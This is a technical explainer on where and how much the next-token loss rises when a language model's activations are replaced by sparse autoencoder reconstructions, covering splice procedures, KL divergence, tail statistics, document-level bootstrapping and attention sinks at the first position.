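# Where in a text the loss rises when a language model runs on sparse dictionary reconstructions

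## What it means to run a model on reconstructed activations

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every candidate for the next piece of it. To do this, it turns each piece of text into an activation vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, which its layers revise one after another. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separate, shallow network that approximates an activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. People can't read raw activation vectors, so they build SAEs in the hope that each direction corresponds to something a person could name, such as a language or a grammatical role. The reconstructed vector almost never equals the original. To find out how much the difference matters, researchers replace the model's vectors with the reconstructions and measure how much worse it predicts text. They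 usually report one average over many predictions, which doesn't show which predictions got worse.

### Tokens, positions and the loss

Before the model runs, a tokenizer splits the text into tokens, which can be words, fragments of words or punctuation marks. Positions are numbered from 1, with one token at each. At position $t$, the model uses tokens 1 to $t$ to give every token in its vocabulary a probability of appearing at position $t+1$. One run over a text therefore produces a prediction at every position, and the correct answer for each is the next token in the text.

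The usual score for a prediction is the cross-entropy loss, $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. The loss is measured in nats because the logarithm is natural. It is 0 when $p$ is 1, 0.69 nats when $p$ is one half, and 6.9 nats when $p$ is one in a thousand. Each additional nat means that the probability of the right token is smaller by a factor of about 2.72.

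Modern language models are typically transformers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the transformer's residual stream, which at each position is the running sum of the token's starting vector and the outputs of all the layers so far. Every layer takes its input from this sum and adds its output back in. Only one kind of component, the attention head, moves information between positions. A head at position 4 computes a weight for each position from 1 to 4 and adds a weighted mixture of information from those positions to the stream at position 4. It can't use position 5, which holds the token that the model has to predict at position 4. The other main components, the feed-forward layers (also called MLPs), work on each position separately.

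### What a sparse autoencoder computes

Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, wrote an activation vector $\mathbf{x}$ as a fixed bias plus a weighted sum of directions:

$$\mathbf{x} \approx \mathbf{b} + \sum_i f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_i$$

Each $\mathbf{d}_i$ is a dictionary direction of length one, and the weight $f_i(\mathbf{x})$ is zero for most $i$ on any given input. The dictionary has many more directions than the vector has dimensions, so the same vector can be written in many ways, and requiring most weights to be zero narrows them down.

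An SAE finds the weights in one step and rebuilds the vector in another. In the notation of Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma Scope*, an open collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models, the encoder and decoder are

$$\mathbf{f}(\mathbf{x}) = \sigma(\mathbf{W}_{\text{enc}}\mathbf{x} + \mathbf{b}_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{\mathbf{x}} = \mathbf{W}_{\text{dec}}\,\mathbf{f}(\mathbf{x}) + \mathbf{b}_{\text{dec}}$$

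The columns of $\mathbf{W}_{\text{dec}}$ are the dictionary directions, and $\hat{\mathbf{x}}$ is the reconstruction. The function $\sigma$ produces the zero weights. In early designs it was ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero. The TopK version in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) keeps the $k$ largest weights and sets the rest to zero. The JumpReLU version in Gemma Scope sets weights below a learned threshold to zero. L0, the average number of nonzero weights per input, is the standard measure of sparsity.

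Training adjusts the matrices and biases to reduce the squared reconstruction error $\lVert\mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}}\rVert^2$, usually with a penalty for using too many or too large weights. (TopK needs no such penalty, because $k$ fixes the number of weights in advance.) These two aims conflict, so keeping the sum readable means accepting some error. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (Shu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) explains that a network with no pressure towards sparsity could reproduce its input without separating anything in it, while too much pressure loses information.

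Squared error depends on the scale of the activations, which differs between models and layers, so researchers divide it by the error of a trivial competitor that always answers with the mean activation $\bar{\mathbf{x}}$. The result is the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU), which Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, write as

$$\text{FVU} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\lVert\mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}}\rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\lVert\mathbf{x}-\bar{\mathbf{x}}\rVert^2}$$

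with $\mathbb{E}$ for the average over activations. Zero means perfect reconstruction; 1 means no better than the mean. Two properties of FVU limit its use here. It is a ratio of averages, so a few activations of enormous size can dominate both halves of it. And it stops at the activation: as Lieberum and colleagues note, it takes no account of what an error does to the model's predictions. A large error along a direction that later layers ignore costs nothing, and a small one along a direction they depend on can be expensive.

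The SAE also works on one vector at a time, and its only information about neighbouring tokens is what the language model has already put into that vector. The reconstruction error at a position therefore depends only on that position's activation, though the error's effect on predictions can depend on more than that.

### The splice, step by step

Splicing means replacing a model's activations at one site, such as the residual stream after the twelfth layer, with their reconstructions and letting the forward pass continue. The procedure needs two runs over the same text.

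1. Run the unmodified model. At each position $t$, record the probability $p_t$ that it gives to the actual next token.
2. Start a second run and stop at the chosen site. Up to this point nothing differs from the first run.
3. Pass the activation vector at each position through the SAE, and put the reconstruction $\hat{\mathbf{x}}$ in its place.
4. Let the remaining layers compute as usual on the replaced vectors.
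5. Record the new probability $\tilde{p}_t$ of the same actual next token.

The per-token loss increase is the spliced loss minus the original loss on one prediction. Since each loss is minus a logarithm, the difference is the logarithm of a ratio:

$$\Delta_t = -\ln \tilde{p}_t - (-\ln p_t) = \ln\frac{p_t}{\tilde{p}_t}$$

If the splice halves the probability of the right token, the loss rises by 0.69 nats, whether the probability fell from 0.8 to 0.4 or from 0.002 to 0.001. The loss can also fall, because a distorted activation sometimes happens to raise the probability of the token that came next. Since a probability can't rise above 1, the splice can't reduce the loss on any prediction by more than the original loss, but there is no limit to how much it can increase it.

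The splice cost is the average of the $\Delta_t$ over an evaluation set. The term comes from Delisle and Tan; Lieberum and colleagues call the same quantity delta LM loss, and Gao and colleagues delta cross-entropy. A splice cost of 0.1 nats means that the geometric mean probability of the right token fell by about 10 per cent, though the change at any single token can differ from this.

$\Delta_t$ depends only on the probability of the token that actually came next, so a splice could redistribute probability among all the other candidates and leave $\Delta_t$ at zero. Gao and colleagues therefore also measure the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which compares the two whole distributions. The divergence from the original distribution to the spliced one is the average of $\ln(p/\tilde{p})$, the same log ratio that gives $\Delta_t$, over all possible next tokens, weighted by their original probabilities.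 This average is never negative, although individual terms can be.

### The fraction of loss recovered

A splice cost of 0.1 nats is hard to judge by itself, so many papers set it against a worst case in which the researcher replaces every activation at the site with a vector of zeros. This takes a third run. Writing $L_{\text{orig}}$, $L_{\text{SAE}}$ and $L_{\text{zero}}$ for the average losses of the three runs, the definition of Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, amounts to

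$$\text{fraction of loss recovered} = 1 - \frac{L_{\text{SAE}} - L_{\text{orig}}}{L_{\text{zero}} - L_{\text{orig}}}$$

The numerator is the splice cost. A perfect SAE scores 1, and an SAE that always outputs zeros scores 0. *SAEBench*, a benchmark suite (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025), uses an algebraically equivalent form.

Zeroing the residual stream wrecks the model, which makes the denominator of the fraction recovered large. Gao and colleagues object that even a poor reconstruction gets a high score against such a bad baseline. Suppose the original loss is 3.0 nats, the zeroed loss 12.0 and the spliced loss 3.45. The fraction recovered is 95 per cent, but the splice has raised the loss by 0.45 nats, which means the geometric mean probability of the right token has dropped by more than a third. The baseline also depends on the site. A single layer's output is typically a small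 part of the residual stream, so zeroing it does much less harm than zeroing the stream itself, and a score of 95 per cent at one site isn't comparable with 95 per cent at the other.

### Source positions and target positions

A position has two roles in a splice. It is a source position when the SAE's reconstruction replaces its activation, and a target position when its next-token prediction counts towards the score. The two roles are easy to confuse because they share a position number, so a large loss increase at position 4 can be mistaken for a sign that the SAE reconstructed the activation at position 4 badly.

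Suppose a model reads the four tokens "Rome", "lies", "in", "sunny", and the next token in the text is "Italy". A researcher replaces only the activation at position 1, "Rome", with its reconstruction, which keeps the information that the token is a place name but loses the information that the place is Italian. The probabilities below are invented for illustration.

| Target position | Token there | Actual next token | Original probability | Spliced probability | Loss increase (nats) |
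|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rome | lies | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| 2 | lies | in | 0.50 | 0.55 | −0.10 |
| 3 | in | sunny | 0.010 | 0.008 | 0.22 |
| 4 | sunny | Italy | 0.50 | 0.05 | 2.30 |

The prediction at position 1 is unaffected, because predicting a verb after a place name doesn't depend on which place it is. The prediction at position 4 gets much worse because it depends on the country. In the original run, an attention head in a later layer copied the country from position 1. After the splice, the head still attends to position 1, but the vector it copies no longer contains the country. Nearly all of the increase in loss is therefore at position 4, even though the reconstruction error is entirely at position 1. The average over the four predictions is 0.61 nats, which isn't close to the value for any of them.

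Each position attends only to itself and earlier positions, so a reconstruction error can affect the prediction at its own position and later ones, but not earlier ones. Its reach also depends on where in the model the reconstruction is spliced in. If a head before the splice has already copied the country to position 4, the copy is part of that position's activation, and whether it is preserved depends on the reconstruction at position 4. No attention heads remain after the final layer, so an error there affects only the prediction at its own position.

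An ordinary splice replaces the activations at all positions at once, so the loss increase at position 4 combines the effects of errors at positions 1, 2, 3 and 4. Grouping the increases by position shows which predictions got worse, but it doesn't directly show which positions' errors were responsible. To find those positions, a researcher has to change which activations the SAE replaces, for instance by restoring the original vector at position 1 and running the model again. The effects of separate replacements may not add up to the effect of the full splice, because the later layers are nonlinear.

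Evaluation code separates targets from sources, though not always explicitly. The protocol in *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) selects targets with a setting for whether padding tokens (filler that brings short texts up to a common length) count towards the loss. It selects sources with another setting, for whether activations are replaced at every position or only at non-padding ones. Excluding a position from the loss leaves its reconstruction error in the model, where it can still affect later positions.

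### Why the first position is unusual

Some tokenizers put a beginning-of-sequence (BOS) token before the text. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* that position 1 can attend only to itself. When the BOS token is always there, its activation at a given site is therefore the same vector for every text. Without a BOS token, position 1 holds whatever token the text begins with.

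Massive activations are extremely large values that appear in a few activation dimensions at a few positions, often the first. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gives a loose threshold: a magnitude above 100 and at least roughly 1,000 times the median magnitude in the same layer. Some models have these values only at the starting token, while others also have them at full stops, line breaks and words like "and" or "of".

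An attention sink is a position that attention heads attend to strongly regardless of its content. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) notes that the first token can be a sink without being a BOS token, and *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that researchers usually trace sinks to massive activations at the same token. At each position, a head's attention weights add up to 1, so if a poor reconstruction reduces the weight on the sink, the weight on other tokens must increase, and the head's output could change at every later position.

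## Computing the loss increase token by token and describing its spread

Very different sets of per-token loss increases can produce the same splice cost. Delisle and Tan, for instance, report a splice cost of 0.081 nats over 17,558 predictions for GPT-2 small. The loss could have risen by 0.081 nats on every prediction, or by about 7 nats on 200 of them and not at all on the rest. A rise of 7 nats cuts the probability of the right token by a factor of more than a thousand. A researcher has to keep the individual values to tell these cases apart.

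### One row per prediction

The procedure is the two-run splice with some extra bookkeeping.

1. Give each evaluation document an identifier and cut it into sequences, never joining two documents in one sequence.
2. Run the unmodified model on every sequence and save the loss at each target position. The last position of a sequence has no score, because no token follows it.
3. Run the same sequences with the splice and save the losses again.
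4. Subtract the original loss from the spliced loss, and write one row with the document, the position, the current token, the next token, the original loss and the increase.

The row needs both the current and the next token because the SAE may badly reconstruct the activation at a rare current token, and a rare next token may be hard to predict.

What a loss increase means depends on the original loss. A rise of 3 nats can mean that the probability of the right token fell from 0.9 to 0.045, so a good prediction was lost, or that it fell from 0.001 to 0.00005, when the token was already very unlikely. But a splice can't lower a loss by more than its original value, so even random disturbances will tend to hurt the good predictions and help some of the bad ones. A researcher who sorts rows by original loss could mistake this pattern for something specific to the SAE.

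Splicing in the original activations instead of the reconstructions catches most programming errors. The loss increase should then be zero at every token. If any increase is not zero, the code has probably misaligned the tokens or replaced activations at the wrong site.

Rounding can also distort small loss increases. Many models run in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format that can only represent values about 0.016 apart in the range from 2 to 4. If the code also stores losses in this format, an increase of 0.01 nats on a loss of 3 can disappear or come out with the wrong size. Computing the losses in 32-bit arithmetic helps, but it can't restore precision that the model lost earlier in the run. Precision can also vary within one comparison. *Rational Sparse Autoencoder*, a 2026 paper on a new SAE design, runs Gemma-2-2B in bfloat16 but GPT-2 small and Pythia-160m in 32-bit. Rounding hardly matters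 for a large average increase, but it matters more for the share of predictions that improved, because many of those improvements may be tiny.

### Summary statistics for a lopsided distribution

Suppose that a splice changes 10,000 predictions as follows. All the numbers are invented for illustration.

| Number of predictions | Loss increase of each (nats) | Sum (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5.00 | 500 |
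| 4,000 | 0.10 | 400 |
| 5,900 | −0.02 | −118 |
| 10,000 | 0.078 on average | 782 |

The loss rises by 0.078 nats on average, which is close to the real value for GPT-2 small. The median change is −0.02 nats, because 59 per cent of the predictions improved slightly. Readers can't tell from either number that for 100 predictions the probability of the right token fell by a factor of about 150.

Upper quantiles reveal it if they are high enough. Here the 95th percentile is only 0.10 nats, and the 99.9th is 5.00. The 99th falls exactly on the boundary between these two values, so the reported figure depends on the software package's convention. It makes sense to report several upper quantiles and the maximum.

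The most direct measure of concentration is the share of the total that comes from the largest 1 per cent of increases. The 100 largest increases add up to 500 nats, or 64 per cent of the net total of 782. This share would be 1 per cent if all the increases were equal, and 5.6 per cent if they followed an exponential distribution, which has a fairly moderate tail.

When many predictions improve, the largest increases can account for more than 100 per cent of the net total. If the 5,900 improvements were 0.08 nats each instead of 0.02, the net total would fall to 428 nats and the top 1 per cent would account for 117 per cent of it. When the net total is near zero or negative, the share has no useful meaning. Dividing by the sum of the positive increases alone avoids this problem. In the original illustration that sum is 900 nats, so the same 100 predictions account for 56 per cent. The definition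 must state that the top 1 per cent is taken from all predictions. The top 1 per cent of the 4,100 predictions that got worse would be only 41 predictions, which account for 23 per cent.

Without the 100 worst predictions, the mean loss increase is 0.028 nats. This fairly describes the other 9,900 predictions, but it isn't a corrected estimate of the loss increase from splicing in the reconstructions. Removing the largest values lowers the mean of any set of numbers that aren't all equal, and here those values make up the main part of the increase.

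Another option is to average the absolute changes in loss, so that decreases can't cancel increases. *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (2026) does this for a model with an SAE inserted, as part of a mathematical bound on how well the model generalizes. In the illustration, the average absolute change is 0.102 nats. This average is a good measure of total disturbance, but it treats a 1-nat increase and a 1-nat decrease the same. The bound assumes that the loss has a fixed maximum, which ordinary cross-entropy doesn't have.

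### KL divergence and the change in loss

The loss increase depends on which token happened to come next, and the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence removes this element of chance. If $P_t(v)$ is the original model's probability of token $v$ at position $t$, and $\tilde P_t(v)$ is the probability after the splice, then $D_{\text{KL}}(P_t \,\|\, \tilde P_t)$ is the expected loss increase when the next token is drawn from $P_t$.

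An invented example with three possible next tokens shows how much noise the averaging removes. After "The tea was", the original model gives "hot" a probability of 0.5, "cold" 0.3 and "sweet" 0.2. The splice keeps "hot" at 0.5 but changes "cold" to 0.2 and "sweet" to 0.3. The loss doesn't change if the next token is "hot", rises by 0.41 nats if it is "cold", and falls by 0.41 nats if it is "sweet". The KL divergence is $0.3 \times 0.405 - 0.2 \times 0.405$, or 0.041 nats, whichever token comes next. Estimating it by drawing next tokens from the original model and averaging the loss increases would take almost 5,000 draws to get the standard error down to a tenth of the divergence.

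Real text doesn't come from the original model, however, and this is where the two measures part. Let $Q_t(v)$ be the probability that $v$ really does follow in text of this kind. The expected loss increase is then

$$\mathbb{E}_{v \sim Q_t}\!\left[\ln\frac{P_t(v)}{\tilde P_t(v)}\right] = D_{\text{KL}}(Q_t \,\|\, \tilde P_t) - D_{\text{KL}}(Q_t \,\|\, P_t)$$

The right-hand side is the spliced model's distance from the text minus the original model's. If the original model were perfect, $P_t$ would equal $Q_t$, the last term would vanish, and the expected loss increase would equal the KL divergence between the two models. For an imperfect model, the expected loss increase can be larger or smaller than the KL divergence, and can even be negative. Suppose that in real text "cold" follows "The tea was" 20 per cent of the time and "sweet" 30 per cent. The splice then happens to correct the model's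 prediction, so the expected loss increase is −0.041 nats, although the KL divergence is still +0.041 nats.

The change in cross-entropy is not the same quantity as the KL divergence between the two models, though some researchers concluded that it was in a 2024 online discussion about testing SAEs. They correctly noted that the cross-entropy loss equals the KL divergence to the model from a distribution that gives the actual next token probability 1. But each loss is then a divergence between the text and one model. Subtracting one loss from the other doesn't give the divergence between the models, just as the difference between two people's distances from a town isn't the distance between the people.

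*Right Reset* (2026) divides documents into chunks by measuring how much a model's predictions change when the earlier text is removed, using the same log ratio as a splice. It correctly states that the expected ratio equals the KL divergence if the next token is sampled from the model's full-context prediction. Tokens in a corpus aren't sampled this way, so the observed ratio is not an unbiased estimate of the divergence at each position.

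Replacing activations with SAE reconstructions sometimes lowers the loss. In *ScopeSAE*, Zeng, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained one SAE on activations from several layers of Meta's small Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct model. For each token, their method picks the layer whose activation matters most to the prediction and replaces the activation there. With 64 active directions per token, this lowered the average loss by 0.20 nats, while a standard TopK SAE at a single layer raised it by 0.10. The change of −0.20 can't be a KL divergence, because KL divergence is never negative.

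It is less clear whether the model really predicted better. The method intervenes at the layer whose activation contributed most to the probability of the actual next token, so that token must be known in advance. Zeng and colleagues point out that the activation itself depends only on earlier text, but the choice of layer still depends on the next token, which an ordinary splice does not use. *Prisma* (2025), a toolkit for studying vision models, reports cases without this complication, in which some SAE reconstructions lowered the loss of the image models CLIP and DINO. The paper suggests that the SAEs may be removing noise.

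KL divergence can miss damaged tokens because it weights each possible next token by its original probability. Tokens that the original model considered improbable barely count, even when one of them is the actual next token. Suppose the next word is a surname to which the original model gave a probability of one in a thousand, and the splice reduces this to one in ten million. The loss increases by 9.2 nats, but the surname adds only 0.009 nats to the KL divergence. Some researchers see this as an advantage, because changes among improbable tokens may be random noise that doesn't need explaining. Others prefer to look at the actual next token, since a drop in its probability suggests that the splice removed something useful. Storing both values in each row takes only one more number and lets readers use either measure. If the KL divergence is high but the loss barely changes, the splice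 mostly changed the probabilities of tokens other than the one that appeared.

### What is known about the tail

There is little direct evidence on how unevenly a splice raises the loss, and most of it is informal work on GPT-2 small from 2024. One SAE researcher commented that, in a small experiment on a single layer, most data points had similar loss with and without the SAE, but a very long tail had higher loss. This matches the illustration above. The comment is a good reason to look for a tail, but it doesn't help much in estimating the tail's size, because it included no plot or numbers and "data points" could mean single tokens or whole passages.

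More detailed evidence comes from a 2024 analysis of Lambada, a benchmark in which a model has to supply the last word of a passage. The analysts ran GPT-2 small on 1,000 passages with an SAE spliced in at one layer at a time. For each passage, they plotted the change in the log-probability of the correct answer, which is the loss increase with its sign reversed. At every layer, the log-probability rose for some passages and fell for others. The changes got worse on average towards the later layers and varied most at layers 3 and 9. A passage with a large drop at one layer didn't reliably have a drop at the next, so the plots don't identify a fixed set of difficult passages.

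The same analysis shows how outliers can move an average. For each SAE direction, the analysts averaged the change in log-probability over all passages where the direction was active. For some directions the average was positive, meaning that predictions improved on average. But most of those directions were active more often when the prediction got worse, and a few large improvements had pulled their averages above zero.

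However, the spread of loss increases on Lambada may not resemble the spread over all the tokens of ordinary text. Lambada scores only one word per passage, and GPT-2 small got only 26.6 per cent of the 1,000 answers right without any splice.

Another analysis from 2024 did use ordinary text, with 2 million tokens in sequences of 128. It compared SAE reconstructions with random vectors at the same distance from the original activation, and plotted histograms of the KL divergence and the loss increase for every layer. The SAE reconstructions did more damage, and the analyst observed that the whole distribution had shifted, so a few outliers weren't responsible for the higher mean. This is compatible with the remark about a long tail, since the distributions for SAE and random errors could both have long tails. The shift explains why SAE errors do more harm than random errors, but not what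 share of the total harm falls on the worst 1 per cent of tokens. The histograms don't show that share either, because they collect everything above 1 nat at the edge. The analyst gave a 99.9th percentile for the KL divergence but only a mean for the loss increase.

That analysis also compared layers, and its result was rather different from the Lambada one. The best predictor of a large gap between SAE and random errors at one layer was a large gap at another, so some tokens seemed to be difficult for the SAEs throughout the model. The two findings come from different text and different measures, and the gap excludes any damage that random errors would also do. Storing the loss increases at several layers for the same documents would allow a direct test.

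No paper from 2025 or 2026 seems to publish quantiles of the per-token loss increase under an SAE splice. The closest is a breakdown by token type in *Breaking the Block* (2025), which compares ways of training SAEs for chat models. It reports one KL divergence for the whole vocabulary and another for special tokens, the control markers in a chat model's input. Reporting groups separately can show that one does badly, but it doesn't show the spread within a group.

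Researchers do publish such distributions for reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good answers. They compare two versions of the model token by token. In *Learning from Own Solutions* (2026), the KL divergence between a "student" and a "teacher" version is often near zero for the lower three quarters of tokens. The 75th percentile stays around 0.03 to 0.10 nats during training, and the 95th around 0.2 to 0.5. *Sparse but Critical* (2026) likewise finds almost no divergence at the vast majority of tokens after this kind of training. These results make a concentrated distribution under a splice only slightly more plausible, because reinforcement learning changes a model selectively, in whatever way earns more reward, whereas a splice puts some error into nearly every activation.

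### Why to resample documents

An average loss increase over many tokens is less precise than the token count suggests, because tokens from the same passage are not independent. *Rational Sparse Autoencoder*, for example, uses 409,600 tokens to measure how much splicing in SAE reconstructions raises the loss, but these tokens come from 3,200 windows of 128 tokens. Tokens in the same window share a topic, a style and often the same unusual words. If the SAE reconstructs a chemical name badly, the error can affect the next ten predictions, and the name may appear again in the following sentence. Ten damaged predictions from one article are much weaker evidence about text in general than ten from different articles.

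The standard remedy is the bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by drawing many new samples from the data and recalculating the result each time. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), a study of fine-tuned language models, resamples whole clusters and never single rows, because resampling correlated rows individually understates the variance. In one case, only the overall rate was still available for 670 generated answers to 52 prompts. This made a cluster bootstrap impossible, so the paper calculated the uncertainty as if there had been 52 observations.

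For a splice, the cluster is the document:

1. From an evaluation set of $n$ documents, draw $n$ documents at random with replacement, so that some appear more than once and others not at all.
2. Take all the rows of the drawn documents, repeating the rows of any document that appears more than once.
3. Recalculate every statistic from these rows: the mean, the quantiles and the top 1 per cent's share.
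4. Repeat this a thousand times or more, and use the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of each statistic as its 95 per cent interval.

Simple standard-error formulas suit averages, but the top 1 per cent's share is a ratio that depends on the ranking of the values. *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale* (2025), a study of whether language models explain their own answers faithfully, used this kind of percentile bootstrap because correlations pose a similar problem.

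Resampling documents instead of single predictions can give a much wider interval. Suppose that the 10,000 predictions in the illustration come from 100 documents of 100 predictions each, and that the 100 badly damaged predictions all fall in five documents, 20 in each. Resampling single predictions gives an interval for the mean of roughly 0.068 to 0.088 nats, while resampling documents gives 0.038 to 0.128 nats, which is more than four times as wide. The result then depends mostly on how many times the five damaged documents are drawn, counting repeats, which typically varies between one and ten.

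Delisle and Tan resampled whole WikiText articles to calculate intervals for how often SAE directions recur between training runs, and in one experiment they used the same draw of articles for every run. They gave no such intervals for the loss increase from splicing in SAE reconstructions. Resampling whole articles would be right there too, since several of the 256 sequences behind each figure could be paragraphs of one article. Two SAEs are also best compared on the same draws, because a difficult article is likely to raise the loss increase for both. On Qwen-2.5-7B, removing the dominant direction PC1 before the SAE and restoring it afterwards reduced the loss increase from 0.115 to 0.065 nats. One could calculate an interval for this reduction by subtracting one loss increase from the other within each draw.

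Resampling can't reveal failures that are missing from the evaluation set. If one document in a thousand makes the spliced model fail badly, a set of 100 documents will probably include no such document, and every bootstrap draw will miss the failure too. The mathematical guarantee is also weaker for heavy tails. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) proves that resampling whole items gives valid intervals in large samples, but only for values within fixed limits, and a loss increase has no upper limit. A practical test is to double the number of documents and see whether the mean and the 99.9th percentile stay roughly the same. If one new document moves them noticeably, the interval from the smaller set was too narrow.

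## Testing whether the first position and massive activations carry the loss

The loss increase at each token doesn't show which positions' reconstructions caused it. The first position is an obvious candidate, because it often has massive activations and serves as an attention sink. A researcher can test this by replacing only the first position's activation with its reconstruction, then replacing the activations at all other positions instead, and comparing the loss increases.

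### Splicing selected positions

The test takes one ordinary run and three spliced runs over the same text.

1. Run the unmodified model and save the loss of every prediction.
2. Replace the activations at all positions with their reconstructions. This is the full splice.
3. Replace only the activation at position 1.
4. Replace the activations at all positions except position 1.
5. For each spliced run, average the loss increases over the same target positions, from position 2 to the last one that has a next token.

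Step 5 leaves out the prediction at position 1 because that prediction depends on no other position's activation. Its loss increase belongs on a separate line in the results. It is also useful for checking the code because, apart from rounding, it must be the same in steps 2 and 3 and zero in step 4.

If a model also has massive activations at later positions, the researcher should repeat the test on every position whose activation norm is more than, say, ten times the median. For a fair control, the researcher should replace the activations at an equal number of ordinary positions, because replacing more positions usually raises the loss more, wherever they are.

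A tokenizer that always adds a BOS token creates a different problem, because the SAE makes the same error at position 1 in every text. Testing on ten thousand documents would give a precise estimate of that error's effect, but an SAE trained from another random start may make a different error. One reason to expect this is that Delisle and Tan found 62 SAE directions in Llama-3.1-8B that are active almost exclusively at the BOS token, and only 3 per cent of them recurred in other training runs. The test therefore needs several SAEs as well as many documents.

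### Why the parts need not add up

Suppose the average loss increases by 0.03 nats when only position 1 is replaced, 0.05 nats when every other position is replaced, and 0.12 nats in the full splice. The first two increases add up to 0.08 nats, and the remaining 0.04 appears only when both sets of errors are present.

Replacing the activation at position 1 alone raises the loss by 0.03 nats here, a quarter of the 0.12-nat increase from the full splice. Restoring the original activation at position 1 during the full splice lowers the increase to 0.05 nats, a reduction of 58 per cent. The percentages differ because the first measures the harm of an error at position 1 when the rest of the text is intact, while the second measures the benefit of repairing that error when the rest is already distorted. A single percentage doesn't show which of these was measured, so it's better to publish all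 three average increases.

Single predictions show how such gaps arise. In the invented cases below, the original model gives the right token a probability of 0.5.

| Case | Only position 1 replaced | Only the others replaced | All replaced | Sum of the two partial increases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either source of information is enough | 0.45 (0.11 nats) | 0.40 (0.22 nats) | 0.05 (2.30 nats) | 0.33 nats |
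| The model needs both sources | 0.05 (2.30 nats) | 0.05 (2.30 nats) | 0.05 (2.30 nats) | 4.61 nats |

In the first case, a country's name appears at position 1 and again later in the text, so the model can copy it from either place and makes a serious mistake only when both copies are damaged. In the second case, the model has to combine two facts, so losing one is as bad as losing both.

Attention sinks are another reason to expect a gap. If an error at position 1 weakens the sink, heads in later layers attend more to other tokens. This shift may do more harm in the full splice, where those tokens' activations are also reconstructions, than when only position 1 is replaced.

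### Replacing one token or all of them

The 2024 analysis that compared SAE errors with random errors of the same size in GPT-2 small also tested replacing only the activation at token 32. This was done in 16,000 contexts, and the KL divergence was tracked over the next 16 tokens. The divergence was lower than when all activations were replaced, but the SAE error still caused more than twice as much as a random error at both token 32 and token 33. The only exception was token 33 at layer 11, where very little of the model remains to pass an error on.

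The analyst tested whether SAE errors are worse than random ones because they reinforce each other across positions. SAE errors at neighbouring tokens could all be wrong in the same way, while random errors point in unrelated directions. SAE errors were still worse when the analyst changed only one activation, so reinforcement can't be the whole explanation.

In this model, the first position isn't the only source of damage. Replacing token 32, an ordinary position, disturbed the prediction there and at later positions while the first position was intact. The analyst didn't publish a splice of position 1 alone, so its share of the total damage is unknown. That share can't be worked out by multiplying the effect at token 32 by the number of ordinary positions, because the effects aren't necessarily additive.

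A smaller experiment replaced the layer 6 activation at position 48 and compared each SAE reconstruction with 500 random vectors at the same distance from the original. Some reconstructions did about as much damage as the average random vector, and many did far more. Even without the first position, the damage would probably be uneven across the remaining positions.

### How an error at a sink reaches later tokens

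In GPT-2 small, one dimension of the first position's activation reaches about 3,000, roughly a hundred times the typical value at later positions. A 2025 analysis traced most of this growth to the feed-forward part of the third layer. The value also jumps in an early layer of Llama 3.2, but it builds up gradually through Gemma-2-2B.

Later heads respond to this value when they decide where to attend. A head makes a query vector from the position it is working on and a key vector from each position it can see. The dot product of the two is a score, and the attention weight on position $j$ is

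$$a_j = \frac{e^{s_j}}{\sum_i e^{s_i}}$$

where $s_j$ is the score of position $j$. In GPT-2 small, from the fifth layer onwards, almost every query has a positive dot product with the part of the key that comes from the huge dimension. The first position therefore gets a high score whatever the text is about.

Suppose a head gives the sink a score of 6 and each of 50 other tokens a score of 0, so the sink gets 89 per cent of the attention and the others share 11 per cent. If a reconstruction error lowers the sink's score by a tenth, to 5.4, the others share 18 per cent, and the head copies two thirds more from ordinary tokens. The same thing can happen at every later position, because they all use the sink's key.

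This matters because a head that attends to a sink usually has little effect. In the middle layers of GPT-2 small, the value vector that heads copy from the first position is unusually short, so attending there adds little to the residual stream. When attention moves from the sink to ordinary tokens, the head adds content that the original model would have left out.

The 2025 analysis tested the link by changing the huge value by a small step in each direction. Raising it increased attention to the first token in 99.9 per cent of the combinations of head and position from the fifth layer to the last, and lowering it reduced that attention. The test used very little text. A sink can also form without massive activations. In a related experiment, a GPT-2-style model with separate learned vectors for the first position developed a sink even though its activations there stayed between −3 and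 3.

Normalization, however, rescales each activation to a standard size before a layer reads it. In GPT-2 small, this shrinks the first position's activation, and any error in it, by a factor of about 100. An error that would be serious at an ordinary token can therefore have almost no effect at position 1, and only an error that is large relative to the huge value should disturb the sink.

Whether the SAE makes such an error depends partly on how much weight large vectors get in training. Under squared error, a 1 per cent error on a vector of length 3,000 counts 900 times as much as a 1 per cent error on a vector of length 100. Gao and colleagues avoid this by rescaling every activation to length one before passing it to the SAE. They use contexts of 64 tokens, so the first position supplies one training vector in 64 and has no extra influence.

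Equal influence doesn't necessarily lower the spliced loss. Delisle and Tan trained SAEs with a similar rescaling and undid it before the splice. The spliced loss was 4.13 nats for GPT-2, compared with 4.11 without rescaling, and 2.66 for Qwen-2.5-7B, compared with 2.50. The increase may come from larger absolute errors on the massive activations, but it could also come from ordinary tokens.

### Where the dominant direction comes from

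The first principal component (PC1) is the direction along which activations vary most, meaning the unit vector $\mathbf{v}_1$ along which their squared deviations from the mean are largest on average. A few enormous activations can almost entirely determine this direction. Delisle and Tan found that PC1 accounts for 97 per cent of the variance at the middle layer of GPT-2.

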